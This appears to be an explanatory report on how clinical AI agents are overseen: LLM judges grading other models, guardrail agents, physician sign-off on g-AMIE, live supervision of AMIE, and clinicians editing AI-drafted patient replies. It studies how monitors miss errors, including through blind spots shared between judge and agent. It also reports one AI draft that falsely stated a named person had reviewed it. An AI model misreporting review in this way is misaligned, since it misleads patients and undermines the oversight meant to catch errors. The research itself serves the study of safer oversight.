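In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025), from the company Ufonia and the University of York, tested judges against known errors. They wanted to detect unsafe behaviour by agents that take a patient's history. They created 80 safe written dialogues across ten clinical areas, then had a language model produce two hazardous versions of each, for a total of 240. In one kind of hazard, the agent responds badly when the patient disagrees with its summary. As with the seeded errors described earlier, the researchers knew where they had put the hazards, so they did not need a panel to vote.

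Ten clinicians each labelled 24 dialogues from one clinical area, spending about five minutes on each. They caught 95% of the hazardous dialogues and wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones. The researchers gave the same task to six language models, a setup they called BehvJudge. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 99.9% of the hazardous dialogues over five runs and also wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones.

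The test probably overstates how well both the models and the clinicians spot hazards. Two thirds of the dialogues were hazardous, so graders had good reason to stay alert. A language model also wrote the hazards, and other models may recognise these more easily than subtle mistakes in real conversations. Only one clinician read each dialogue, so the experiment cannot show how often clinicians would have agreed. Lim and colleagues accept that future work needs several graders per case and real clinical dialogues.

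False alarms also matter much more when hazards are rare. The table applies some of the measured rates to 10,000 hypothetical dialogues, 100 of them hazardous.

| Grader in the test by Lim and colleagues | Hazards caught | Safe dialogues wrongly flagged | Hazards missed among 100 | False alarms among 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 95% | 16% | 5 | 1,584 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 16% | fewer than 1 | 1,584 |
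| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 15% | 4 | 1,485 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 7% | 8 | 693 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 5% | 20 | 495 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, clinicians would have to read about 1,684 flagged dialogues to find 100 hazards. At five minutes each, this would take 140 hours, compared with 833 hours to read every dialogue. However, about 94% of the flagged dialogues would be safe, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real hazards. GPT-4.1 would flag fewer than half as many dialogues but miss about eight hazards.

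### Matching a divided panel

Developers often defend an AI judge by showing that it agrees with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other. This argument is reasonable if the judge replaces a single physician grading alone. If one physician's opinion was good enough for the purpose, a judge that agrees equally well with other physicians may be too.

Showing that a model agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other is a weak argument for safety, because both rates can be only slightly better than chance. HealthBench's lowest figures, 0.569 between physicians and 0.572 between the model and physicians, are close to this. The similar ranges also do not show that the model and the physicians had difficulty with the same criteria.

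A judge can look much better or worse depending on whether it is compared with any one expert or with the majority. Li, Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%. Some of this gap arises because matching any one of several experts is easier than matching most of them. If three experts each answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, any verdict would match at least one of them 87.5% of the time and the majority 50% of the time. The judge in that study was not necessarily guessing, but guessing can produce a high rate of agreement with at least one expert.

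LLM judges also perform better on some criteria than on others. Collaco and colleagues cite a comparison by Williams and colleagues, in which several LLM judges and clinicians evaluated answers to questions from community health workers. The best judge matched human evaluators on only four of 11 criteria. If safety is among the other seven, a judge with a good average could still be unreliable on safety.

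A more demanding test would combine cases whose answers the researchers know independently, like those Lim and colleagues used, with real cases on which a varied panel agreed after seeing the full record. Cases that still divided the panel are also useful, but they belong in a separate group. A judge that confidently picks a side on those cases hides a disagreement that the hospital may need to discuss.

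### Errors that the judge and the agent share

An AI judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it grades. If the two were trained on similar data, both may have learned the same false claim about a drug. Li, Akhtar and colleagues argue that agreement figures then can't be used to tell accurate evaluation from shared ignorance. GPT models were the only judges in 27 of the 49 studies they reviewed.

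A judge can miss many more of an agent's errors when it shares the agent's false beliefs. Suppose an agent gives 100 wrong answers, and a judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's misses 10% of them, or ten. If 30 of the wrong answers instead come from false beliefs that the judge shares, it passes all 30 and 10% of the other 70, for a total of 37. Running the same judge three times and taking a vote would not help with the 30, because it would probably give the same wrong verdict each time.

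The Mayo Clinic assistant and its judge were the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This does not invalidate the judge's catch rate of 90.2%, because physicians supplied the reference labels. If the judge missed an assistant error that the physicians noticed, that error is already among the 35 misses. But the count leaves out errors that the physicians also overlooked, and the study did not compare the judge with one from another developer. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model may have affected the results. They gave the judge its own source of clinical guidance, which should help when the assistant retrieved the wrong document but may not when the assistant and the judge both misread the right one.

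Lim and colleagues used BehvJudge, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, to compare five agents in 2,100 simulated dialogues. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the highest-scoring agent, at 69%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 64%. It may have been the safest, but model judges sometimes give higher scores to output from their own model family. With a lead of only five points, a second judge from another family would have been worthwhile.

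Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend a judge from a different model family than the agent and, for higher-risk uses, a panel from several families. They suggest measuring how often the panel's members make the same errors before relying on it. This measurement is useful because models from different companies may still have learned from many of the same textbooks and websites.

### When the judge decides what a human sees

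Collaco and colleagues propose that a judge could screen interactions and send the uncertain or possibly unsafe ones to physicians. In their data, the judge flagged 372 responses, including 322 of the 357 incorrect ones. A random sample of 372 would have contained only about 103 incorrect responses. If physicians had read only the flagged responses, they would have skipped the other 913, 35 of which (3.8%) were incorrect.

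No physician would ever see those 35. A miss is more serious when a judge chooses cases for review than when it grades a benchmark, where a wrong verdict slightly distorts a score. The patient in a missed case loses the safeguard of human review, and the hospital's records show that the interaction passed its check.

The physicians who read the flagged responses would miss some errors too. If they recognised 90% of the 322 incorrect responses that were flagged, they would miss about 32. Together with the 35 they never saw, about 67 of the 357 incorrect responses would get through. The physicians might catch more than 90% because most of the flagged responses were incorrect, or less if they deferred to the judge's written explanation, a risk that Collaco and colleagues also raise.

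The judge reported a confidence level with each verdict, so physicians could also review the cases it passed with low confidence. The article does not report the confidence levels for the 35 misses. If they were high, a confidence threshold would not have caught those cases. A rule that sends all cases on certain topics to a physician, such as chest pain or changes to blood thinners, would get those cases reviewed even when the judge is confident and wrong.

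A hospital can estimate what the judge misses by having physicians read a random sample of the responses it passed. In the Mayo Clinic data, a sample of 100 would contain about four incorrect responses. These reviews take extra time and may look wasteful in months when the physicians find nothing. Without them, the hospital would learn about the judge's misses mainly from complaints and injuries.

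### Grading a whole sequence of steps

Most of these studies graded single answers, but an agent can write a good answer and still fail at its task. It might rely on an outdated medication list, cite the wrong record or leave a vital fact out of the handover to a nurse. Dialogue tests reveal some of these failures. In the simulations by Lim and colleagues, the five agents averaged 18% on emergencies within their scope and 33% on emergencies outside it, but 81% on avoiding false claims to be human.

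*Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (Yao, Li and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a protocol for grading the whole sequence, using short episodes. Each episode begins with background material, such as a patient's record and earlier messages, followed by an event that changes the situation. The protocol lists what the agent may do, including answering, asking a question, abstaining or escalating. It also sets out the right decisions and the scoring rules before anyone sees the agent's work.

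In one example, a patient reports worsening shortness of breath after a recent change of medication. Graders following the protocol check whether the agent recognised the warning sign, remembered the medication change and passed the necessary information to a human. A short acknowledgement with a prompt escalation can score better than a detailed answer, whereas a conventional test might reward a clear explanation of possible causes.

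Two qualified annotators independently decide what a good agent should do in each episode, and a third settles their disagreements. Yao and colleagues recommend publishing the type of disagreement alongside the final label, so later users can see which episodes were contentious. The annotators also mark small, specific items. For example, the handover score is the share of required details that are present and correct. Specific items should reduce disagreement about wording, though annotators can still disagree about which details to require.

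Escalation has a separate score, because failing to call a human and calling one unnecessarily do different amounts of harm:

**escalation score = value of correct decisions − (missed escalations × cost of each) − (unnecessary escalations × cost of each)**

Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 episodes, of which 50 need a human. The cautious agent escalates 100 episodes, including 45 of the 50, so it misses five and makes 55 unnecessary escalations. The sparing agent escalates 30, including 28 of the 50, so it misses 22 and makes two unnecessary escalations. The sparing agent has the higher overall accuracy, at 97.6% against 94.0%.

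Weighting the two kinds of error differently can reverse this result. If correct decisions score 0, unnecessary escalations −1 and missed escalations −20, the cautious agent totals −155 and the sparing agent −442. If missed escalations score −2 instead, the totals are −65 and −46, and the sparing agent ranks higher again. The ranking changes when the penalty for a missed escalation is about three times the penalty for an unnecessary one.

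Yao and colleagues require evaluators to declare how heavily each type of error counts before the test, and to have a clinical governance group review those weights. Hospitals may still disagree about severity, with one choosing a ratio of 20 to one and another five to one, but each must state its judgement as a number before it knows which agent that ratio favours. A single ratio may be too crude for an agent that handles both rashes and chest pain, because a missed escalation for chest pain is usually much worse.

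Yao and colleagues have not yet released a set of episodes for their protocol or tested an agent with it. They describe a small pilot as the next step. Until someone runs a pilot, nobody knows how often two clinicians would agree that an episode needed a human.

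## Google's AMIE: a physician signs off after the AI has interviewed the patient

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research agent that questions patients by text chat and works out what might be wrong with them. Google has tried having physicians watch the interview live and having them read it afterwards. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the version built for reading afterwards, g-AMIE ("guardrailed" AMIE). It interviews the patient on its own but may not give individual medical advice. It then writes up the case, and a primary care physician decides what to tell the patient.

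This is approval before action, but the physician approves only the AI's advice, not the questions it asks. The physician and patient therefore don't have to be available at the same time.

### An interview without advice

Vedadi and colleagues define individual medical advice as either a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a drug, a test, a referral or a change of habits.

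The interview has three phases. g-AMIE first takes a general history, covering the main complaint, past illnesses, medication and family history. Once it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it asks questions to tell those diagnoses apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, asks the patient to correct the summary, takes questions and explains that a physician will see the transcript. It is supposed to keep its list of diagnoses from the patient throughout.

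Patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model tuned to be helpful may answer, so a separate guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains advice, the agent rewrites it, making at most three attempts per turn so that the patient isn't kept waiting.

To test this check, the team had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. The students agreed on only 80% of them. For its reference labels, the team averaged the ratings of the two students who agreed most often, which probably raised the score. The model behind the guardrail, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched those labels about 96% of the time. Even at that rate, with about 13 turns per conversation, the check would misjudge roughly one turn in every two conversations. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, because a false alarm only causes an unnecessary rewrite, and a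 miss can happen only when the interviewing agent has offered advice.

### The note and the cockpit

After the interview, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical note with four sections: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses, with reasons) and plan. It writes the first two sections together, then uses them to work out the assessment and plan. Last, it drafts a message to the patient that explains the diagnosis and next steps in plain language.

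Ten outpatient physicians helped design the "clinician cockpit", Google's name for the screen on which the overseer reads all this. Their experience after training ranged from six to more than 30 years. In an hour-long video call with a researcher, each physician first discussed how they take over a patient from a colleague, then spent 20 minutes silently sketching their ideal screen. The researchers suggested they think of the agent as a resident, a physician in training, who checks in by text before finishing a visit. All ten wanted the SOAP format and the full transcript, and they wanted to be able to edit the note.

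The finished cockpit has the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The overseer can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. Overseers in the study later said that two options were too few, and that they also wanted to be able to phone the patient, order tests or call an ambulance.

One of the study's cases shows the reason for the last request. An actor plays Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain. After g-AMIE has summarised her symptoms, she mentions one it hasn't asked about. She vomited twice last week, and the vomit looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE replies that this can be "a sign of something significant", but that it can't recommend tests and that she will receive instructions by email after a doctor's review.

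The overseer added safety advice to her message. In a real clinic, the value of that advice would depend on how soon the overseer opened the case. Telling a patient to go to hospital is a tailored recommendation, so a strict reading of the ban would stop the agent from giving the most urgent advice.

### Sixty cases with patient actors

The team tested the arrangement on 60 scripted cases. Only half involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to diagnose or manage independently under UK guidance. Actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants treat patients, often under some form of physician supervision. Like g-AMIE, the 20 physicians, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants could not give advice, and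 they wrote their own notes and messages.

Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, acted as overseers. The team told them to work as if they were responsible for the patient's outcome. Then 19 other physicians, who had the correct diagnosis for each case, graded the interviews, the notes and the overseers' decisions.

*Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) reports that the actors, overseers and graders did not know whether g-AMIE or a human had conducted the interview. Some may have guessed, because g-AMIE's notes were much longer.

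| Result in the 60 cases | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview kept to the ban on advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Scripted warning-sign questions covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Top diagnosis correct, as graded by an AI model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
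| Overall quality after oversight rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The model that graded the diagnoses was also Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could share some of g-AMIE's mistakes. That risk is smaller here than with most LLM judges because the model compared each diagnosis with the correct answer, and because physician graders also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses above those of the human groups. The plans were much weaker than the diagnoses. g-AMIE's plans covered 38.5% of the next steps in the answer key, and the human groups' plans covered about a third.

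Despite the ban on individual advice, g-AMIE gave or may have given it in six interviews, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in five, and the physicians in 17. Graders were certain of a breach in none of g-AMIE's interviews, 5% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', and 15% of the physicians'. In one borderline case, g-AMIE said that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. A physician clearly breached the ban by telling a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication that they would order blood work and that it was important to adjust the dose.

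Only one grader judged each interview for breaches, and the medical students' disagreements show how uncertain such judgements are, so the difference between five and six is too small to be meaningful. The physicians' figure of 17 probably reflects a real difference, but a breach isn't necessarily bad for the patient, because the ban governs who may give advice and when, and the advice itself may have been good.

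### What the overseers changed

Overseers accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, many of them after editing, and asked for a follow-up consultation in the other four cases. They thought the plan needed a clinically significant change in half of the cases, and that the message needed one in 45%. Overseers commonly added a missing test or sent the patient to a higher level of care. With g-AMIE, they also spent effort cutting text, such as its long justifications of the diagnosis.

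Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. Text consultations may well be slower than phone calls or office visits, so the saving in an ordinary clinic could be smaller. Cases from the human groups took slightly less time to review, probably because their notes were shorter. Overseers described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were trying to write for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once.

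The graders scored each diagnosis before and after the overseer's edits. The edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of g-AMIE's cases, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in 43. They improved it in 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of the other human group's. The edits had more mixed effects on the plans, tending to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse and its arrangements for follow-up better.

If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would happen by chance about 5% of the time. This suggests that oversight made the diagnoses worse, but the evidence is not strong. Vedadi and colleagues conclude only that oversight did not reliably improve them.

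The results could also have explanations other than poor judgement by the overseers. g-AMIE's diagnoses started with high ratings, so edits had more room to lower them than to raise them. An overseer who made both good and bad edits would tend to look harmful on strong drafts and helpful on weak ones, which is roughly the pattern in the results. Vedadi and colleagues raise this possibility.

The graders also knew the correct diagnosis, which made them better judges of whether an edit moved the case closer to the truth but may have led them to penalize caution too heavily. If an overseer added a dangerous but unlikely condition to the list and ordered a test to rule it out, a grader who knew that the patient had something else may have marked this down, although many physicians would want the test for a real patient with those symptoms. The overseers also had no training in the task and didn't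 know whether to imagine an emergency department or a family practice.

These explanations make it harder to blame the overseers, but they aren't evidence that the sign-off helped. The graders considered the overseer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3%, they thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the other 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one. The 93.3% acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the message was ready for a patient.

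Overseers seem to have done better with errors of fact. Vedadi and colleagues found that g-AMIE's rate of invented or misremembered details was 12.5%, compared with 21% and 14.3% for the human groups. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then wrote that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. Based on the edits, the team suggests that overseers consistently corrected such errors, but it gives no count. This is plausible because the overseer sees the transcript beside the note and can compare the two.

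A missing question is much harder to spot. If Amy Zhang had not volunteered the detail about her vomit, the transcript would not have mentioned it, and the note would still have matched the transcript. g-AMIE left about a third of the scripted warning-sign questions unasked. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician wouldn't ask all of them either, but a clinician who is still talking to the patient can go back and ask. The overseer could do so only by requesting another consultation.

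These results don't show how often overseers caught g-AMIE's errors. The team did not plant errors in the drafts, a method researchers use to measure automation bias, and did not track whether overseers corrected each of g-AMIE's wrong diagnoses. The scores before and after editing show only the net effect of all the edits, so a few valuable corrections could be hidden among many small changes.

### How fair the human comparison was

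The clinicians were doing an unfamiliar job. Primary care physicians normally tell patients what they think during the conversation, and medical schools often teach students to link each question to a possible diagnosis. In this study, they had to question a patient by text, keep their conclusions to themselves and write a message for somebody else to approve. They received instructions but no training. g-AMIE's designers had built it for this task, and a second agent checked its replies before they went out, whereas nobody checked the clinicians' replies.

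Stutz and Harris acknowledge that the workflow probably leads to a significant underestimate of clinicians' abilities. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the physicians' last place. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants had more experience, with medians of eight and six years compared with 4.5 for the physicians, and may have been more used to taking a history without immediately discussing a diagnosis.

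The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether g-AMIE takes a better history than a physician in a normal appointment. A clinic considering g-AMIE would want to know whether a physician who reviews its work does better than the same physician seeing the patient directly. The study did not test this, because the overseers held no consultations of their own. It took its consultation times from earlier work.

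The scores before and after editing are less vulnerable to this problem, because they compare each g-AMIE draft with its own edited version. They also give the least support to the idea that a physician's approval makes the agent safer. The paper reports them prominently, which counts in its favour because Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all its authors.

### Watching the conversation live

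The first study of AMIE with real patients used a different kind of oversight. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. They were patients of a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the chats took place between April and November 2025.

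This version ran on newer Gemini 2.5 models, and g-AMIE's ban did not apply to it. At the end of the chat, it told patients about possible diagnoses, worded tentatively as things to discuss at the appointment. No physician approved these messages beforehand. A physician watched each conversation live through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician's camera and microphone were off.

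Seven specialists in internal medicine shared the supervision. They had instructions to interrupt if any of four things happened:

- the patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or someone else;
- the conversation with the AI caused the patient significant distress;
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

The team began with ten patients, then paused recruitment while staff read the transcripts to check that the supervision was working. The team made no changes and resumed recruitment. The supervisors did not stop any conversations during the study.

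Supervisors made three smaller interventions during or at the end of the chat. One supervisor asked about symptoms to check for an emergency and found none. Another clarified when a patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a patient's operation was still to come, when it had already happened. Supervisors also spoke to each patient straight after the chat, so they could correct a mistake without interrupting.

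With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same rule as for Hippocratic AI's test calls. Three percent of the 1,452 urgent visits the practice booked during the study would be about 44. The true rate could easily be much lower, but it could also be higher for a broader group of patients. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded people with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. They also knew a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge AMIE or try to mislead it.

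The screening failed to exclude two of the 114 people who started a chat. They wanted help with a pregnancy-related or mental health problem that the booking had not mentioned, and they left the study. None of the participants needed emergency care, so the study could not show what AMIE would do with a real patient like Amy Zhang.

The number of stops also depends on what supervisors considered harmful. A wrong diagnosis was a reason to interrupt only if the supervisor thought it could cause harm. Physicians reviewed 98 of the patients' records eight weeks after their visits and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one, or something very close, in 88 cases, and had ranked it first in 55 of them. The remaining ten patients had read a list without the right diagnosis, and no supervisor had stopped the chat. This may have been reasonable, because live supervision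 was there to catch immediate danger, and the main check on the diagnosis was an appointment with a physician within days.

The physicians who made that second check were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary before seeing the patient, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to look at either. They still examined the patient and made their own diagnosis, which is far more than an overseer in the g-AMIE study could do. In the other 44 surveys, physicians rated preparing with AMIE as somewhat harmful once and never as very harmful. Some supervisors worried that AMIE's list could make a physician fixate on the wrong diagnosis.

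AMIE also wrote a plan for each patient, which the researchers did not show to patients or physicians. Graders who did not know who had written each plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the physicians', but they rated the physicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The physicians had the advantages of an examination, the medical record and, often, AMIE's interview. These advantages are also reasons to expect more from a physician who sees the patient than from one who signs off on a text file.

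Supervising every chat from start to finish, and helping patients with screen-sharing beforehand, saves no physician time. Brodeur and colleagues call this approach resource-intensive, although they consider it a gold standard for safety. Some companies use arrangements between live supervision and sign-off after the interview. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. The patient may read a bad reply before the doctor does, but the doctor can correct it soon afterward. Doctors must still be available whenever patients are chatting, which is the constraint g-AMIE was meant to remove.

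The Boston study did not test whether g-AMIE's later sign-off works with real patients, but a larger trial may come closer to doing so. In February, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced that Google and Included Health, an American healthcare provider, would compare AI with standard practice in virtual care. The announcement does not specify whether physicians will watch the conversations live, approve the advice afterwards or step in only when the AI calls them. Google has since said that the study has launched.

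## Physicians editing AI-drafted replies to patients

Many hospitals already use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, a simpler task than interviewing patients. A patient writes to a clinic through its portal, a secure website or app linked to the medical record. The model drafts a reply, which a clinician edits, discards or sends. The model cannot send the message, order a test or change a prescription, so this is the simplest form of approval before action. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

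AI drafts appeal mainly because patients send so many messages. They sent 153% more in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*), and primary care physicians receive almost 50 a day (Biro and Ratwani, *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*). Before Stanford tried AI drafts, replies there took an average of 4.3 minutes each. At that rate, answering 50 messages would take more than three and a half hours.

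### From message to draft

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford's 2023 pilot worked. The hospital forwarded each eligible message to Epic, the company that makes its record software. GPT-3.5 Turbo then categorized the message as general, results, medications or paperwork. The category determined the instructions for a second model, GPT-4, which also received details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit. The clinician saw GPT-4's draft alongside the patient's message and could start with the draft or with a blank reply. The system skipped messages that had attachments, were not in English or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf.

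A clinician answering a portal message has some advantages over the physicians who signed off on g-AMIE's interviews. The clinician often knows the patient, can open the whole record and would have had to write a reply anyway. GPT-4 had a few data fields and one note, so the clinician often knows something important that was missing from its input. That knowledge only helps if the clinician thinks about the patient's message as well as the draft.

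*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* describes a reply to a patient whose knee pain had improved on its own but whose elbow hurt. The 103-word draft mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy referral, explained where test results would appear and invited the patient to book another appointment. The physician's reply was 59 words and began with the draft's opening. The draft had also ended with a line stating that a named person had reviewed and edited the message, although nobody had done so yet. A clinician who sent such a draft unread would be telling the patient that it had been reviewed. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* describes interviews with 40 patients, nearly all of whom insisted that a clinician review AI drafts before sending them.

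### Four flawed drafts among 18

A simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 offers a direct measurement of the catch rate. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory recruited 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. They came from 13 clinical sites, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors:

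- a typing error in the name of a medication;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's illness as a stomach bug, when the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs urgent treatment.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address each error adequately, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, so the catch rate per error was 25% to 35%. The rate was lowest for the most alarming case, the missed ketoacidosis, which only five physicians noticed. One physician corrected all four drafts.

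Medical Economics reports that seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent the flawed drafts without any edits. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those four to eight as careful reviewers.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use. Only one participant had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just sent a flawed one. Clinicians' confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how many errors they catch.

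The four errors required different kinds of checking. A physician could compare the drug name with the medication list and the vaccine advice with current guidance. The other two drafts might have seemed fine to someone who checked them sentence by sentence. To catch those errors, the physician had to consider what else could cause the symptoms. Biro and Ratwani, who co-wrote the study, point out that a suggested diagnosis makes less likely ones harder to consider. They also suggest that physicians may be less critical of drafts that match their expectations, and that reliable automation makes people less watchful. The simulation wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

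The study was small, so its results are uncertain. If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate among similar physicians could be from about 9% to 49%. All 20 worked in one region, and their mistakes could not harm a real patient. They might be more careful with a patient they know. They all worked from drafts, so the results do not show how many would have overlooked ketoacidosis when writing a reply from scratch.

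The share of flawed drafts was also high for errors of this kind, at four in 18 (22%). Routine work probably contains fewer dangerous drafts, which makes each one easier to miss. Physicians could catch more errors when they are responsible for real patients, but fewer when errors are rare, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Still, a catch rate of about a third is too low for a hospital to rely on editing as its main protection.

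### Why edited replies resemble the draft

Even when clinicians edit a draft, it influences the final reply, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A 2024 study from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, compared replies that six radiation oncologists wrote themselves with GPT-4 drafts that they edited. The replies answered questions from cancer patients in 100 invented scenarios, which GPT-4 also generated. The oncologists wrote their own replies first. When they edited the drafts, they did not know whether a human or a model had written them, and in 31% of cases they believed that a human had written GPT-4's text.

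The oncologists considered 58.3% of the drafts acceptable without editing and 82.1% safe. They judged that 7.1% could put the patient at risk if left unedited, and that 0.6% could lead to death. The most common reason for the risk was that GPT-4 had not told the patient urgently enough to seek care. These percentages are consistent with a total of 156 assessments. If that is the total, the 0.6% represents one physician's judgement of one draft. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

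The anchoring result depends less on the model's age. The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the oncologists had written by hand. The oncologists often kept the educational material, which suggests that they found it useful, and a busy doctor's own reply may well leave out things that patients would like to know. But a habit of keeping the draft's text would also preserve any false reassurance in it, so similarity alone doesn't show whether the oncologists kept good additions or left mistakes uncorrected.

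Physicians may also leave errors in drafts because correcting them takes effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. Their task was annotation rather than medicine, but the comparison is reasonable, since a physician who suspects ketoacidosis has to abandon the draft and probably phone the family, while accepting the draft takes one click. In the portal simulation, however, at least 13 physicians left an error in a drug name uncorrected, probably because they didn't notice it, since fixing it would have taken seconds.

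A better-written draft may need less editing without being safer to the same degree. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages and thought that drafts from two models managed by the hospital needed less editing than drafts from Epic's tool. The hospital-managed models' drafts improved on Epic's most in completeness and empathy, and less in correctness.

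### Whether drafts save time

Stanford's pilot lasted 35 days and included 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. Garcia and colleagues compared it with a 35-day period that ended a week before the pilot began. They used the record system's logs to measure time and surveys to measure burden.

| Measure at Stanford | Before the pilot | During the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting a reply | 113.0 seconds | 118.3 seconds |
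| Writing the reply | 146.7 seconds | 149.5 seconds |
| Whole reply | 259.7 seconds | 267.9 seconds |
| Reported task load, 0 to 100 | 61.3 | 47.3 |
| Reported work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | 1.95 | 1.62 |

The falls in task load and exhaustion were statistically significant, but none of the changes in time was. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. This is believable, but only 73 clinicians completed both surveys, there was no comparison group, and people often report feeling better when they try something new. Clinicians may also feel less effort partly because they are doing less of the thinking that would have caught an error. In the portal simulation, 80% of physicians said the drafts reduced their mental workload, and the group missed two thirds of the errors.

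The pilot could easily have failed to detect a real reduction in reply time. On average, clinicians used a draft for 20% of the replies that had one available. But the clinicians who used drafts most wrote fewer replies than others, and the average counts imply that drafts contributed to only about one in nine of all replies. If each of those had taken a full minute less, the average reply would have been six or seven seconds faster, a difference well within random variation. Use also varied by job, with primary care pharmacists starting with the draft 44% of the time and primary care physicians and advanced practice clinicians 15% of the time.

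Later results from other places are similar:

- NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes more than 55,000 messages from October 2023 to August 2024. Clinicians used about 20% of drafts and responded 7% faster. The saving was about 20 seconds, and reviewing and editing might offset it, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.
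- *Poetic or Prosaic?* reports that clinicians used 2,264 of the 21,073 drafts they were shown, or 11%. Use declined over time, although clinicians said the drafts saved time.
- *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts. In live pilots, use was low, nearly all drafts needed edits, and measured time savings were inconsistent.

In a study at Columbia University's medical center, patients received replies 29.5% sooner when clinicians used Epic's drafting tool, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*. But the average wait for a reply across all messages rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced the tool. The first figure may partly reflect which messages clinicians chose to use the tool for, since a request for an appointment is easier to draft and quicker to answer than a question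 about chest pain. The study was retrospective, as Overton (2026) notes in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, so the tool may not have caused either change. After-hours work did not fall meaningfully.

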